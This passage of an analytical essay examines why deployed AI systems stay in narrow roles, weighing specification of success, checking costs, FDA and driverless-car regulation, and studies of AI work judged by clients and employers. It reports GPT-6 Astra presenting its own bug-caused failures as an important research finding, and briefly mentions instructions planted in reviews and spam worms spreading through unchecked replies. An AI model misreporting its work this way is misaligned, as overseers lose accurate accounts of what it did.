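| Fully verifiable | Nothing | Arithmetic, formal proofs, code with a complete specification |
| Ideally verifiable | Facts that somebody could supply | Code with an ambiguous specification, medical diagnosis |
| Unverifiable | Something with no settled answer | Creative writing, open-ended advice |

Ideally verifiable tasks correspond to the conditions reading, and unverifiable ones to the objective reading. Ordinary unreliability is then how far a model's actual results fall below its ceiling. The freelance tasks in *SWE-Clar* show both δᵣ and ordinary unreliability. GPT-5.6 Luna did much better when given the complete requirements, which closed δᵣ, but even then it failed a quarter of the tasks.

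In this scheme, "verifiable" means that the available facts settle the answer, however long it takes to check. Despite its names, the scheme therefore doesn't capture how easy an answer is to check. Wei's example of a claim about a bison-and-broccoli diet would count as ideally verifiable, although testing it would take years.

The ceiling can also understate how well a task can be done. A request for a birthday poem leaves almost everything open, so its ceiling is very low if *Y* is one particular poem, even though the person who asked would be happy with many different poems. Majumdar treats all programs that pass the same tests as equivalent, and a similar allowance for poems would raise their ceiling a lot. Majumdar supports the claim that ceilings differ by pointing out that the best models' scores have bunched together well below the maximum on most writing benchmarks, but near 100%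 on mathematics benchmarks. That fits the theory, but scores could also bunch together because the leading models have had similar training, or because the judges never give full marks.

According to the theory, errors in a long output accumulate without limit where distant parts depend on each other, as in an essay, but stay bounded where each part depends mainly on its neighbours. Majumdar puts code in the second group. That seems doubtful for large programs, since the agents in *SpecBench* failed when features that worked separately had to work together. Majumdar also shows that a perfect checker can limit the errors by occasionally correcting the output, as the chess software could have done.

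MYCIN's judges disagreed over penicillin, and it isn't obvious which part of the gap that disagreement belongs to. Identifying the microbe might have settled it, or the specialists might have kept disagreeing about how much risk to accept. Either way, a model that had to prescribe before the lab results came back could have done every other step perfectly and still had half the judges disagree with its prescription.

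## The rival explanation from cost, liability and organisation

A hospital considering such a model would ask what it costs to run, whether the law allows it, who pays if a patient is harmed, and how many staff would have to change how they work. On this explanation, firms keep AI narrow because of expense, liability or disruption to staff, even where a general system could do more. In some cases they do so because the law requires it.

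### The model is cheap and the check is not

Using a large general model for a small job can waste money. Suppose the hotel chain pays 2 cents each time a large model routes a complaint. A small model trained only for routing would cost 0.2 cents per complaint, but $50,000 to build. (These prices are invented.) The small model pays for itself after

N = F / (g − s) = 50,000 / (0.02 − 0.002) ≈ 2.8 million complaints,

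where F is the cost of building it, and g and s are the costs per complaint of the general and the specialised model. No hotel chain should get that many complaints, but a large bank handles that many card payments in days. Cost is therefore a good explanation of why fraud detectors and ranking systems have mostly stayed narrow models.

Cheaper general models weaken the cost explanation. If the hotel chain could cut its cost per complaint from 2 cents to a seventh of that, roughly the saving OpenAI gets from one of the models behind Dots, the specialised model would need to handle about 58 million complaints to pay for itself.

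Cost is a much worse explanation of confined roles, because the expensive part of a confined role is the person. A manager on $30 an hour who spends a minute on each draft reply adds 50 cents to a 2-cent reply. To save money, the chain would keep the model and drop the check. The check is worth keeping only if

q × L > c,

where q is the chance that a draft contains a mistake the manager would catch, L is what that mistake would cost the chain, and c is the cost of the check. With q at 1% and c at 50 cents, the average mistake has to cost more than $50. A hospital facing a $10 million claim over a wrong dose should pay 50 cents for a check even if it catches one mistake in a million.

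L includes only the losses that fall on the firm, which helps explain why some builders settle for a proxy while others narrow the task. A feed that harms teenagers costs the platform little until somebody makes it pay, as 48 states did with Meta, while a hospital expects to be held liable for a wrong dose from the first day. But q can still hide a specification problem, because some of the mistakes may be failures to meet requirements nobody stated.

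### Medical devices and their intended use

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical devices for a stated use. Most AI devices reach the market through a route called 510(k), according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). This route requires the FDA to find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale in its intended use, technology and performance. It would be hard to find an equivalent for a model that can do almost anything.

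The FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 the year before, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA has not yet authorised a device that uses generative AI. *How AI is used in FDA-authorized medical devices* (Singh, Bapna and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 1,016 authorisations and found that the most common use is measuring things in medical images.

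One cleared product, UpDoc, seems to contradict the spokesperson. Adults with type 2 diabetes tell the app their blood sugar readings and meals by voice or text and get insulin instructions back. Its maker calls it the first FDA-cleared medical software with a language model that talks to patients, according to *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a commentary by the law firm Steptoe. The language model handles the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose from a plan set by the patient's doctor. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* mentions a "Conversation Service" but never a language model, which may be why the agency doesn't count UpDoc as generative.

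The FDA cleared UpDoc without a clinical study. It also approved a list of changes the company may make later without applying again, such as adding languages or new brands of insulin. Every change has to pass all the company's tests and leave the "deterministic insulin dosing logic" unchanged. A company can promise this because the dosing logic is a calculation, and it could hardly promise the same about a conversation.

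The FDA could check the dose because somebody had specified it exactly, but the language model handled the conversation, which nobody can specify. The insurance-approval team divided its work in much the same way. Both cases make more sense if the designers were asking how much harm a mistake could do and who would catch it.

In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how it might regulate generative devices. The FDA's concern is close to the conditions reading. It says that methods designed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices, and that testing every conceivable input may be unreasonable (quoted in DHInsights, *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices*, 2026). It suggests testing them roughly as medical schools test students. A device would first take an exam covering clinical knowledge, safety and communication, among other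 things, and then be tested on real cases. The standard might be a panel of clinicians or the median clinician.

MYCIN's makers did something similar in the 1970s, and societies license doctors this way without having written down what good medicine is. If the FDA adopts this approach, it could approve a fairly broad medical model, and medicine would then be a weaker example for the claim that unspecified success keeps deployed AI narrow.

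Someone still has to set the pass mark, so the rule itself raises the problem of specifying success. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that manufacturers should derive their pass marks from "design inputs", the written requirements a device has to meet. The FDA paper doesn't discuss how to write these requirements for a device whose outputs vary, a question Lenz thinks should arguably come before those about risk and testing.

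Formal FDA policy could take months or years, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive that most generative tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space", for example by sticking to administrative work. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," she said. These companies are staying out of regulated uses because they don't know what the FDA will require, so a clearer idea of good medicine wouldn't help them much.

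Congress has also exempted some software from device rules. The exemptions cover software for administration and general wellness, as well as some tools that advise clinicians, provided that the clinician can independently review the basis for the advice. Such a tool can qualify even if specialists disagree on the question it addresses, as long as the clinician can check the reasoning behind its advice.

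Regulating by intended use can also favour general products over narrow ones. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, as Steptoe notes, and the FDA has never reviewed ChatGPT for that use. A narrow app that offered to treat depression would probably need authorisation. El-Mhamdi and colleagues complain that the EU's AI Act similarly restricts some specialised models more than general ones. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom than an eye surgeon to operate on an eye.

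*Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing doctors and hospitals are lobbying the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices. The groups argue that developers are best equipped to evaluate their own tools, which is reasonable but also convenient for doctors and hospitals. If liability moved to developers, hospitals would have less reason to restrict a device, and developers would have more.

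### Driverless cars and the edge of the map

By March 2026, Waymo was running driverless taxis in ten US metropolitan areas and expected approval for ten more by the end of the year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Waymo robot taxis now running in 10 US cities* (2026). EVMagz reports that it was soon giving 500,000 paid rides a week, ten times as many as in May 2024. Each service has a boundary. Engineers call the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions a car is built to handle its *operational design domain*, and California has long required companies to declare theirs when they apply for a permit. At the end of 2025, Waymo offered freeway rides in only three areas, according to its *2025 Year in Review* (2025).

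The definition of a good taxi ride doesn't change when a car crosses a county line or joins a freeway. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov called freeway driving "easy to conceive, yet hard to truly master", as quoted in KQED's *Waymo Expands Service to Bay Area Freeways and San José Airport*. Waymo gave freeway rides to employees and their guests for more than a year before opening them to the public.

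The objective reading therefore can't explain these limits. The conditions reading explains them better, because each new city has odd junctions and local habits that nobody at Waymo could list in advance. But Waymo has to show that the car copes with them, not list them, and that takes a long time even when everyone agrees on what to count.

A rule of thumb from statistics gives an idea of how slow. After n miles without a fatal crash, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about

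3 / n crashes per mile.

US roads see a little over one death per 100 million miles. To show that its cars were at least as safe as a rate of 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would need about 250 million miles without a fatal crash. If each of Waymo's 500,000 weekly rides averaged six miles (a guess), that would take about a year and a half. Less serious crashes are more common, so the company could compare their rates sooner. But driving in sunny Phoenix is poor evidence of safety in snow, so a cautious regulator would want separate evidence for each condition and would expand the car's permitted area piece by piece.

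Human drivers don't have to do any of this. A teenager who passes one short test in a quiet suburb can legally drive through a blizzard in a city they have never seen. Lawmakers assume that a person's skill will carry over to new conditions, but they don't yet assume this of a machine. They have some reason to treat the two differently, since one software fault can appear in thousands of cars on the same day.

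Part of the limit is legal. Waymo can sometimes go from mapping a city to selling rides within months, but progress is much slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis, according to Briefly's *Waymo Co-CEO outlines path to 1 million weekly trips in 2026*, a summary of an interview. The software and what counts as a good ride are presumably the same in those places.

### Should AI be specialised?

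El-Mhamdi and colleagues think firms are right to prefer specialised systems, and would like them to go further. They measure specialisation by how many different tasks outsiders can ask a system to do, not by its size. A recommendation feed with trillions of parameters is specialised by this definition, and so is a general model in a confined role.

Security is one of their main reasons. A model that accepts long, free-form instructions gives an attacker more ways to get around its rules. A general model also has to be trained on varied text, much of it from unreliable websites, and planted or private data is harder to spot in that mixture than in a million similar invoices.

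El-Mhamdi and colleagues also argue that specialised systems are easier to audit. Engineers build large programs from modules that each do one defined job, so that they can test each module separately and give it only the access it needs. SHA-256, for example, only turns a file into a short fingerprint, so researchers have been able to study it thoroughly for decades. If an attacker takes over a module with little access, the damage stays small. El-Mhamdi and colleagues would typically keep a running AI model off the internet and away from the user's files.

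The early Rufus couldn't put anything in the basket. That limit looks more sensible given that Rufus read customer reviews, where a dishonest seller could have planted an instruction, though Amazon may not have had this risk in mind. Six of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed also let their agents read data but not change it. Restricting access isn't a complete defence, because a model that only writes email replies can still spread a spam worm if nobody checks the replies.

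The security argument has mixed support as an explanation of what firms do. Dots act inside their users' accounts, which is nearly the opposite of what El-Mhamdi and colleagues recommend, and OpenAI has just made them cheaper.

A second argument for specialisation is about performance. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) starts from the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no learning method beats the others when averaged over every possible problem. A method therefore does well by fitting its particular problem. Computing power is also finite, so a system that uses it all on proteins should do better on them than one that also has to learn to fold laundry. Training on several tasks at once can even make a model worse at each, if the tasks require conflicting changes to its parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues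 compare this to evolution and markets, which tend to reward whoever fits a niche best.

Goldfeder and colleagues give good examples of specialisation. AlphaFold set a new standard by concentrating on protein structure, and an ordinary chess program easily beats Magnus Carlsen, probably the best human player ever. But the theorem averages over every possible problem, including ones with no pattern, while the tasks people pay for have a lot in common. A model that has learned to write clear English can use that skill in both a legal letter and a lab report. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that shared structure helps, and note that some large models route each query to a specialised part of the model. A customer still sees one general model, which can also run a chess program when a task requires one.

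Most companies don't seem to choose specialist models for their performance either. The teams Pan and colleagues interviewed mostly narrowed the task and left the general model unchanged.

Goldfeder and colleagues also unintentionally come close to making the specification claim. They reject several definitions of general intelligence partly because nobody could measure progress towards them, and they call precise measurement one of the strongest catalysts of progress. If they are right, specialised systems may do well partly because it is easier to tell when a protein is folded correctly than when a system is generally intelligent.

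### Forty years of electric motors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known version of the organisational explanation in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between the invention of a method, the development of products that use it, and the spread of those products through the economy. Invention can be very fast, but the spread takes decades because it depends on how quickly people and institutions change.

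Their main historical comparison is electricity, which brought factories little benefit for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station. Owners who swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved less than they had hoped. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around the production line, which also meant hiring and training people differently. A company that adds a chatbot to an old procedure may similarly gain little until it reorganises the work.

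Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool from the medical software company Epic for warning hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, by which time a warning was not much use. The goal was clear enough, but the test measured the wrong thing, so the failure supports the explanation based on checking as well as their own.

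They also warn against confusing how many people use AI with how much they use it. In an August 2024 survey, 40% of US adults had used generative AI, but it took up at most 3.5% of working hours. Those figures are old now, but many of ChatGPT's billion users may also use it only a little.

This explanation is weak because it fits almost any new technology. It predicts delay, but is much less useful for predicting which tasks AI will take on first. Programmers took up agents quickly, perhaps because they could change their own tools without asking anyone, and perhaps because they already had tests. Narayanan and Kapoor don't treat specification as a rival explanation. They expect describing what is wanted to become a bigger part of people's jobs, and point out that anyone who has outsourced a software project knows how much work that takes.

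### Pressures towards generality

Several economic forces favour general models. A developer who spends $1 billion on one model and sells it for a thousand uses has spent $1 million per use, and few builders of specialised models could match its quality for that amount.

Stein's paradox, a result in statistics, also gives some support to general systems. Pooling three or more separate estimation problems, even unrelated ones, gives a lower expected total error than solving each by the standard method on its own data. The guarantee covers only the total, so any one estimate may get worse. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that the result leaves out the cost of computing and assumes that all the data is safe to learn from.

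They also mention a finding from economics that suggests the opposite of the specification claim. If a company can't easily write down what it needs from a supplier, it has a strong incentive to buy the supplier and do the work itself. The hotel chain could connect one tool that routes complaints, another that sets refunds and a third that writes replies, but somebody would have to specify what each passes to the next. One general model would remove those hand-offs. So when success is hard to specify, the chain can have a reason to choose a broader system, even if it still wants a manager to look at the result.

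The manager's role may be temporary. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the independent writer Gwern Branwen argued that systems that act would outcompete systems that only advise people. The economic reason was that a system that only advises has to wait for a slow and expensive human. The other reason was that a system that chooses its own actions, including what data to collect and what to compute next, will learn to do the job better.

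In the hotel example, dropping the check cuts the cost of a reply from 52 cents to 2 cents. A chain that drops it can undercut a rival that keeps it, unless its mistakes cost more than it saves. Ten years after Branwen's essay, Muse and Dots have moved in the direction he predicted, but he gave little weight to how long liability and habit could delay a company. The change may be more gradual in medicine, where Steptoe expects UpDoc's successors to give the language model a growing share of the decisions.

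## Work judged by clients and employers: which explanation the results favour

The hotel chain can stop paying a manager to check replies only if the manager would have sent nearly all the drafts unchanged. In several recent studies, researchers measured this kind of acceptance by giving finished AI work to the people who would normally accept or reject it, or to judges standing in for them, and recording their decisions.

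### What each explanation predicts

If incomplete instructions hold AI back, a model should do much better when it gets a better brief. If the model's own limits hold it back, a better model should do much better with the old brief. The other explanations also have consequences we can look for.

| What holds AI back | Better brief, same model | Better model, same brief | What else we should see |
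|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listed all the conditions | Large gain | Gain if the model finds or guesses the missing ones | Work that meets the stated requirements but not the unstated ones |
| People disagree about what is good | Little gain | Little gain | Judges split over the same piece of work |
| Nobody can check results cheaply | Little gain | Gain that is hard to detect | Automatic scores far above people's judgements |
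| The model makes too many mistakes | Little gain | Large gain | Failures on things the brief plainly asked for |
| Cost, liability or organisation | Little change in use | Little change in use | Good work that nobody uses |

A better model can succeed on an old brief because it works more accurately or because it guesses better what the client left out. To tell these apart, an experiment has to vary the model and the brief separately. *SWE-Clar* did this for freelance programming and found that both changes helped, but a program graded the work. When people judged the work, researchers have mostly varied only the model.

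### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real problems that users reported in open-source software. An agent reads the report and changes the code, and automated tests then check the result. In March 2026, METR published a study of whether the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes go in, would accept such work.

Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a machine had written them. The changes came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 265 of the changes had passed the automatic tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

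METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted by maintainers got an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted acceptance was 24 percentage points below the automatic score, compared with 35 points without the adjustment. Even after allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests.

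Nearly a third of the human changes that had once been good enough failed a second review, although maintainers judged them to be 90% of the way to acceptable on average. This is some evidence that people disagree about what is good enough, at least in the last few details. But the problems were old, the projects' standards may have changed, and the reviewers didn't have the automatic checks they normally rely on.

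Some of the rejected AI changes passed the tests but didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Others worked, but the code was long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Acceptance barely rose from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, but many changes that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality, so the later models did get better at meeting requirements that the problem report didn't mention.

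METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each agent had one attempt and no reviewer comments, while human developers usually revise after feedback. Better prompting might fix many of the problems. The study also covered only one benchmark and one agent set-up, and its newest model is now more than a year old. METR found weak evidence that acceptance was improving more slowly than automatic scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when METR counted only the best model at each date.

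METR's *Research Update* from August 2025, an earlier and smaller study, gives more detail about the missing requirements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time (±19 points). METR's staff reviewed 15 of its results by hand and found none ready to merge. Four of the 15 had passed all the developers' tests, but Claude had not written adequate tests for any of those four, and three had missing or poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would take 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four.

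METR read every task description and judged that an agent could complete the task without private knowledge, because the projects hold all their discussions in public and document their rules well. A new volunteer would be expected to look at a few neighbouring files and notice that each has documentation. The description did omit this requirement, but the agent also failed to look for it.

A fairly cheap experiment could show whether the brief or the agent is the main obstacle for this kind of work. METR suggests that project-specific instructions with good examples might narrow the gap. If a page of such instructions made most of the changes acceptable, the main obstacle was the brief, but if the agent read them and still left out the documentation, the main obstacle was the agent.

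### Freelance projects on unchanged briefs

The longest record of AI work judged by a client's standards comes from freelance projects. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collects 240 of them, mostly jobs freelancers had already done through Upwork. Each includes the brief, any files the client supplied, and the professional's finished work. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one, the client wants a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company wants a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a voiceover it has recorded.

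Three judges compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the share of the AI's work that passes.

The best score on the benchmark was 2.5% when it came out in October 2025. By July 2026 the best score was 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The middle column converts the published rates into projects.

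| Agent or model | Projects accepted, of 240 | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (October 2025) | 6 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | 10 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 (July 2026) | 15 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (July 2026) | 20 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 (July 2026) | 38 | 15.8% |

新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives Fable 5's first published score as 16.1%. That score covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. If Fable had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6%.

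Because the briefs didn't change, the rise in scores is good evidence that the agents' limited capability had been holding scores down. But *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the agents' setup also changed. The first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. In July, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision.

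Two comparisons suggest that tools were only part of the cause. Brand and Burnham report that Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4%, even though it already had much more time and software than the first agents. In July, Fable 5 completed nearly twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in the same kind of set-up. Fable's budget was $150 per project instead of $50, but mostly to offset its higher prices.

The failures also suggest a lack of capability. In the first round, 36% of the results were incomplete and 18% included corrupted or empty files. One agent drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Another delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes, a mistake that a clearer brief could not have prevented. The most common fault, poor quality, affected 46% of results and is harder to classify. A client who orders a logo doesn't usually specify that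 it shouldn't look like a child's drawing, but a competent illustrator would know that without being told.

Mazeika and colleagues also found support for the specification claim. They tried marking the projects against detailed lists of requirements, but a design could meet every requirement on its list and still look unprofessional, so they asked the judges for an overall verdict instead. They could therefore measure success without being able to write down what it required.

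They report that the judges agreed 94% of the time. This sounds like proof of a shared standard, but it proves very little when nearly everything fails. Two judges who each accepted 3% of the projects at random would agree

0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 94%

of the time. There is better evidence from a separate exercise in which judges compared two AI results and could also call a tie. They gave the same answer 57% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, and chose opposite winners only 6% of the time. People without a written standard seem to rank this work in roughly the same order.

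The benchmark provides little evidence about the jobs that are hardest to specify, because Mazeika and colleagues excluded many of them. They left out work that needs conversation with the client or a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that success stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a person would need increased, whereas on METR's tasks it falls. Models still failed at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music, while current models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. Errors that build up over many steps can't be the main problem here, unless human hours are a very poor guide to how many steps an agent needs.

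A complete brief also doesn't guarantee a good result. GDPval is OpenAI's set of tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing. According to *DAYJOB* (2026), expert graders rated 89% of the 220 tasks in GDPval's public subset as well specified. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham put the best model's result at 74% on GDPval, counting ties with the professional, and about 4% on the freelance projects. Both sets give the agent everything it is supposed to need, so the large gap must come from something else, most likely the 3D models, animations and other media that the freelance clients wanted.

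A low success rate also turns into a cost problem. The average project cost $633. If success is unrelated to price, a client who tried Fable 5 first on every project would save about

0.158 × $633 ≈ $100

per project in freelancers' fees. The client would have to run the agent and inspect its work for less than that, when the agent's budget alone could be as high as $150. At 80% success, the saving would be about $506 and the client would hardly need to do the sum.

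### An automatic client

The judges in the original study took 11 minutes on average to decide whether to accept a project, about a sixtieth of the time the median project took to make. Checking still requires a person, and the Center for AI Safety tried to replace that person with an AI judge that opened the files and inspected them as a client would.

It adjusted the judge until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier models matched the human rate of about 3%, then ran the judge on two newer models.

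| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

For GPT-5.5, that means people accepted 15 projects and the judge accepted about 43. Even if those 43 included all 15 that people accepted, a client who relied on the judge would pay for 28 unacceptable projects, or 65% of those it accepted.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order. That is useful to a developer checking whether a new version beats the old one, but much less useful to an employer deciding whether to send a particular floor plan to the customer.

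GPT-5.5's work on an apartment renovation shows how an AI judge could accept a bad result. The client wanted a picture of the redesigned bathroom based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but the 3D model GPT-5.5 built was crude and misshapen, as anyone who opened it would see at once. The Center for AI Safety says that an AI judge that can't operate the software reliably won't inspect the model.

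This result fits the checking explanation well. It also shows that checking and capability are hard to separate, because the judge failed for lack of the same computer skills as the workers. A model that learned to use 3D software properly would presumably get better at both doing the work and judging it.

### An employer's own tasks

In October 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, gave six models 11 tasks of the kind it normally gives to its own staff, in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background information as a new employee would get. Each had one attempt at each task and no human help.

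In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Epoch staff marked the AI models' work against the requirements they would apply to a colleague's. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. As with the 40 requirements in the earlier calculation, a result can meet most of its requirements and still be unusable.

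The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. The specification claim predicts this pattern, and it's some of the best evidence for the claim in any study where an employer judged the work. But coding is also where developers can most easily train models against automatic checks, so the models had probably had more training on the well-defined tasks. Eleven tasks are far too few to separate the effect of clear definition from the effect of training. Open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined tasks, so a clear definition was not enough for them.

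The individual mistakes are more informative. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the abilities of the models it was testing. No supervisor would think to warn against this in a brief, and a competent researcher wouldn't need the warning, so I would count it as a failure of skill.

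Fable 5.1's failure at graphic design is harder to attribute to one explanation. Epoch had supplied many examples of its house style, but Fable produced a chart with too much information, while a human designer produced a simple one. Examples are supposed to replace a written standard when nobody can write one, but here they worked only for the designer. Perhaps Fable failed to identify what the examples had in common, or perhaps the designer knew things about Epoch's readers that examples couldn't convey.

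*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch again tested models on its own work in November. It tested six, including the two newer models in the title, and again none met its standard for employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general ability, so even the best general scores didn't guarantee acceptable work.

Epoch now partly automates the drawing of basic charts in its daily work, and it dropped that task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets a chart right on the first try. In February, AI failed all of the tasks that Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to hand over. Epoch thus started using AI for a job soon after the results became good enough, which counts slightly against the organisational explanation. But Epoch is a small group of AI specialists and nobody gets hurt if a chart is wrong, so a hospital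 would be a much harder test.

### When a program decides

Agents can do poorly even when a program can decide whether they have succeeded, which suggests that vague standards are not the whole problem. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) tests agents on over 1,000 long professional tasks with verifiable outcomes, covering 55 fields of work done on computers. More than 250 industry experts helped to build the tasks. In the hardest tier, the usual combinations of models and agent software fully passed less than 1% of tasks on average.

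A definite test for success therefore isn't enough, as McCarthy and Minsky already knew. The 1% doesn't measure how much professional work AI can do, because it comes from the tier meant to be hardest and averages over both weak and strong set-ups. It's also reliable evidence about capability only if the instructions, unlike the incomplete briefs in *SWE-Clar*, mention everything the program checks.

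*Agents' Last Exam* attributes the gap between high benchmark scores and limited deployment largely to poor evaluation, because common benchmarks don't measure sustained performance on valuable work. This is close to the sociological version of the specification claim. But if agents mostly fail when tested on that work, then poor evaluation was hiding a lack of ability, and companies lost little by keeping AI in small roles. Better tests could still help developers see what to improve.

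In The College Fix's *Far from human level*, a researcher named Sun similarly attributes models' low scores on real-world job tasks to a lack of practical experience with execution-heavy work and to trouble choosing a method or changing it after a failure. Neither problem has much to do with knowing what the result should be.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a research task that also had a clear score. Agents tried to invent a way of training models that was as good as a recent human method they had never seen. They could run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments to check their progress, but the best result in the first round was 15% of the human method's gain. Most people couldn't do this task either, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary office work, but it does show that an agent can have a definite target and quick feedback and still fall far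 short.

### Missing knowledge or missing skill

None of these studies changes the brief while keeping the agent the same, but Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) did so in *Ignorance or Incompetence?*. They built 15 professional tasks, such as scoring the risks in contracts and auditing airline bookings, whose correct answers depend on rules that an agent can't look up or work out.

One task is to calculate the cost of a product from a list of its parts. The imaginary company adds 12% for overheads at each level of assembly. It counts a part with no price as costing nothing, and if the list says that a part contains itself, it enters −1. Somebody who knows accounting could produce a sensible answer without knowing these rules, but could not guess the −1.

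Claude Opus 4.8 attempted each task five times with a short document containing the rules and five times without it. Both sets of attempts used the same instructions, which were to follow the "established in-house specification", or common practice if the agent couldn't find one. A program marked every answer. Tian and colleagues also gave the document to a second agent using a weaker model, Qwen3.6-Plus.

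| Agent | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 of 75 attempts passed | 51 of 75 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Not tested | 17 of 75 |

In the first row, the same model went from failing every time to passing 68% of the time once it had the rules. In the last column, agents with the same rules passed between 23% and 68% of the time. This small experiment therefore shows failures from both missing knowledge and missing skill. On the costing task, Tian and colleagues also gave Opus a document that looked right but had three of the rules wrong. Opus failed all five times, so the improvement came from the correct information and not just from having a document to follow.

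The 0% is weak evidence about ordinary work, because Tian and colleagues designed the tasks so that nobody could pass without the rules. A newly hired accountant would also have scored zero without them, though the accountant would probably have asked for help. The size of the improvement therefore doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Tian and colleagues cite more typical examples from other benchmarks. On telephone-support tasks, a manual of procedures raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 34% to 52%. On scientific programming problems, background notes from scientists raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 26% to 35%. Both models are old, but gains of 9 to 18 points seem a more realistic guide to how much a better brief can help.

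The remaining failures are evidence about skill. When it had the rules, Opus passed eight of the 15 tasks every time and failed three every time. The three included a deep search through a company's records and an update to a stock count. More information of the same kind didn't help with any of them.

Tian and colleagues then investigated why Qwen failed. They put the rules and data for two tasks directly into a conversation, so that the model had no files to find and no tools to use. They also shortened the data for one task slightly. Qwen repeated every rule correctly and reached the right answer in all 20 conversations, though it had failed all ten attempts at the same two tasks as an agent. The trouble therefore probably came from finding the files, using the tools or saving the answer in the required form. An employer who saw only the wrong totals might have rewritten the rules instead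 of checking those steps.

### Weighing the explanations

For whole projects, the capability explanation has the most support. Scores on the freelance projects rose sixfold while the briefs stayed the same, and many of the failures involved requirements the client had stated.

The missing-conditions explanation has the best experimental support, because changing only the information changed the results. It applies most clearly to facts that exist only inside an organisation. Even a more intelligent model can't deduce that a company writes −1 for a part that contains itself. It has to ask, or find the rule where somebody has recorded it. Capability still matters, because a better agent would know when to ask.

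The balance between the two may shift as models improve. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 office tasks, of which the best model, Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. METR's maintainers saw a similar change, from code that didn't work to code that worked but ignored the project's conventions. If this continues, the remaining failures will increasingly look like problems with the brief, even if most of the past improvement came from skill.

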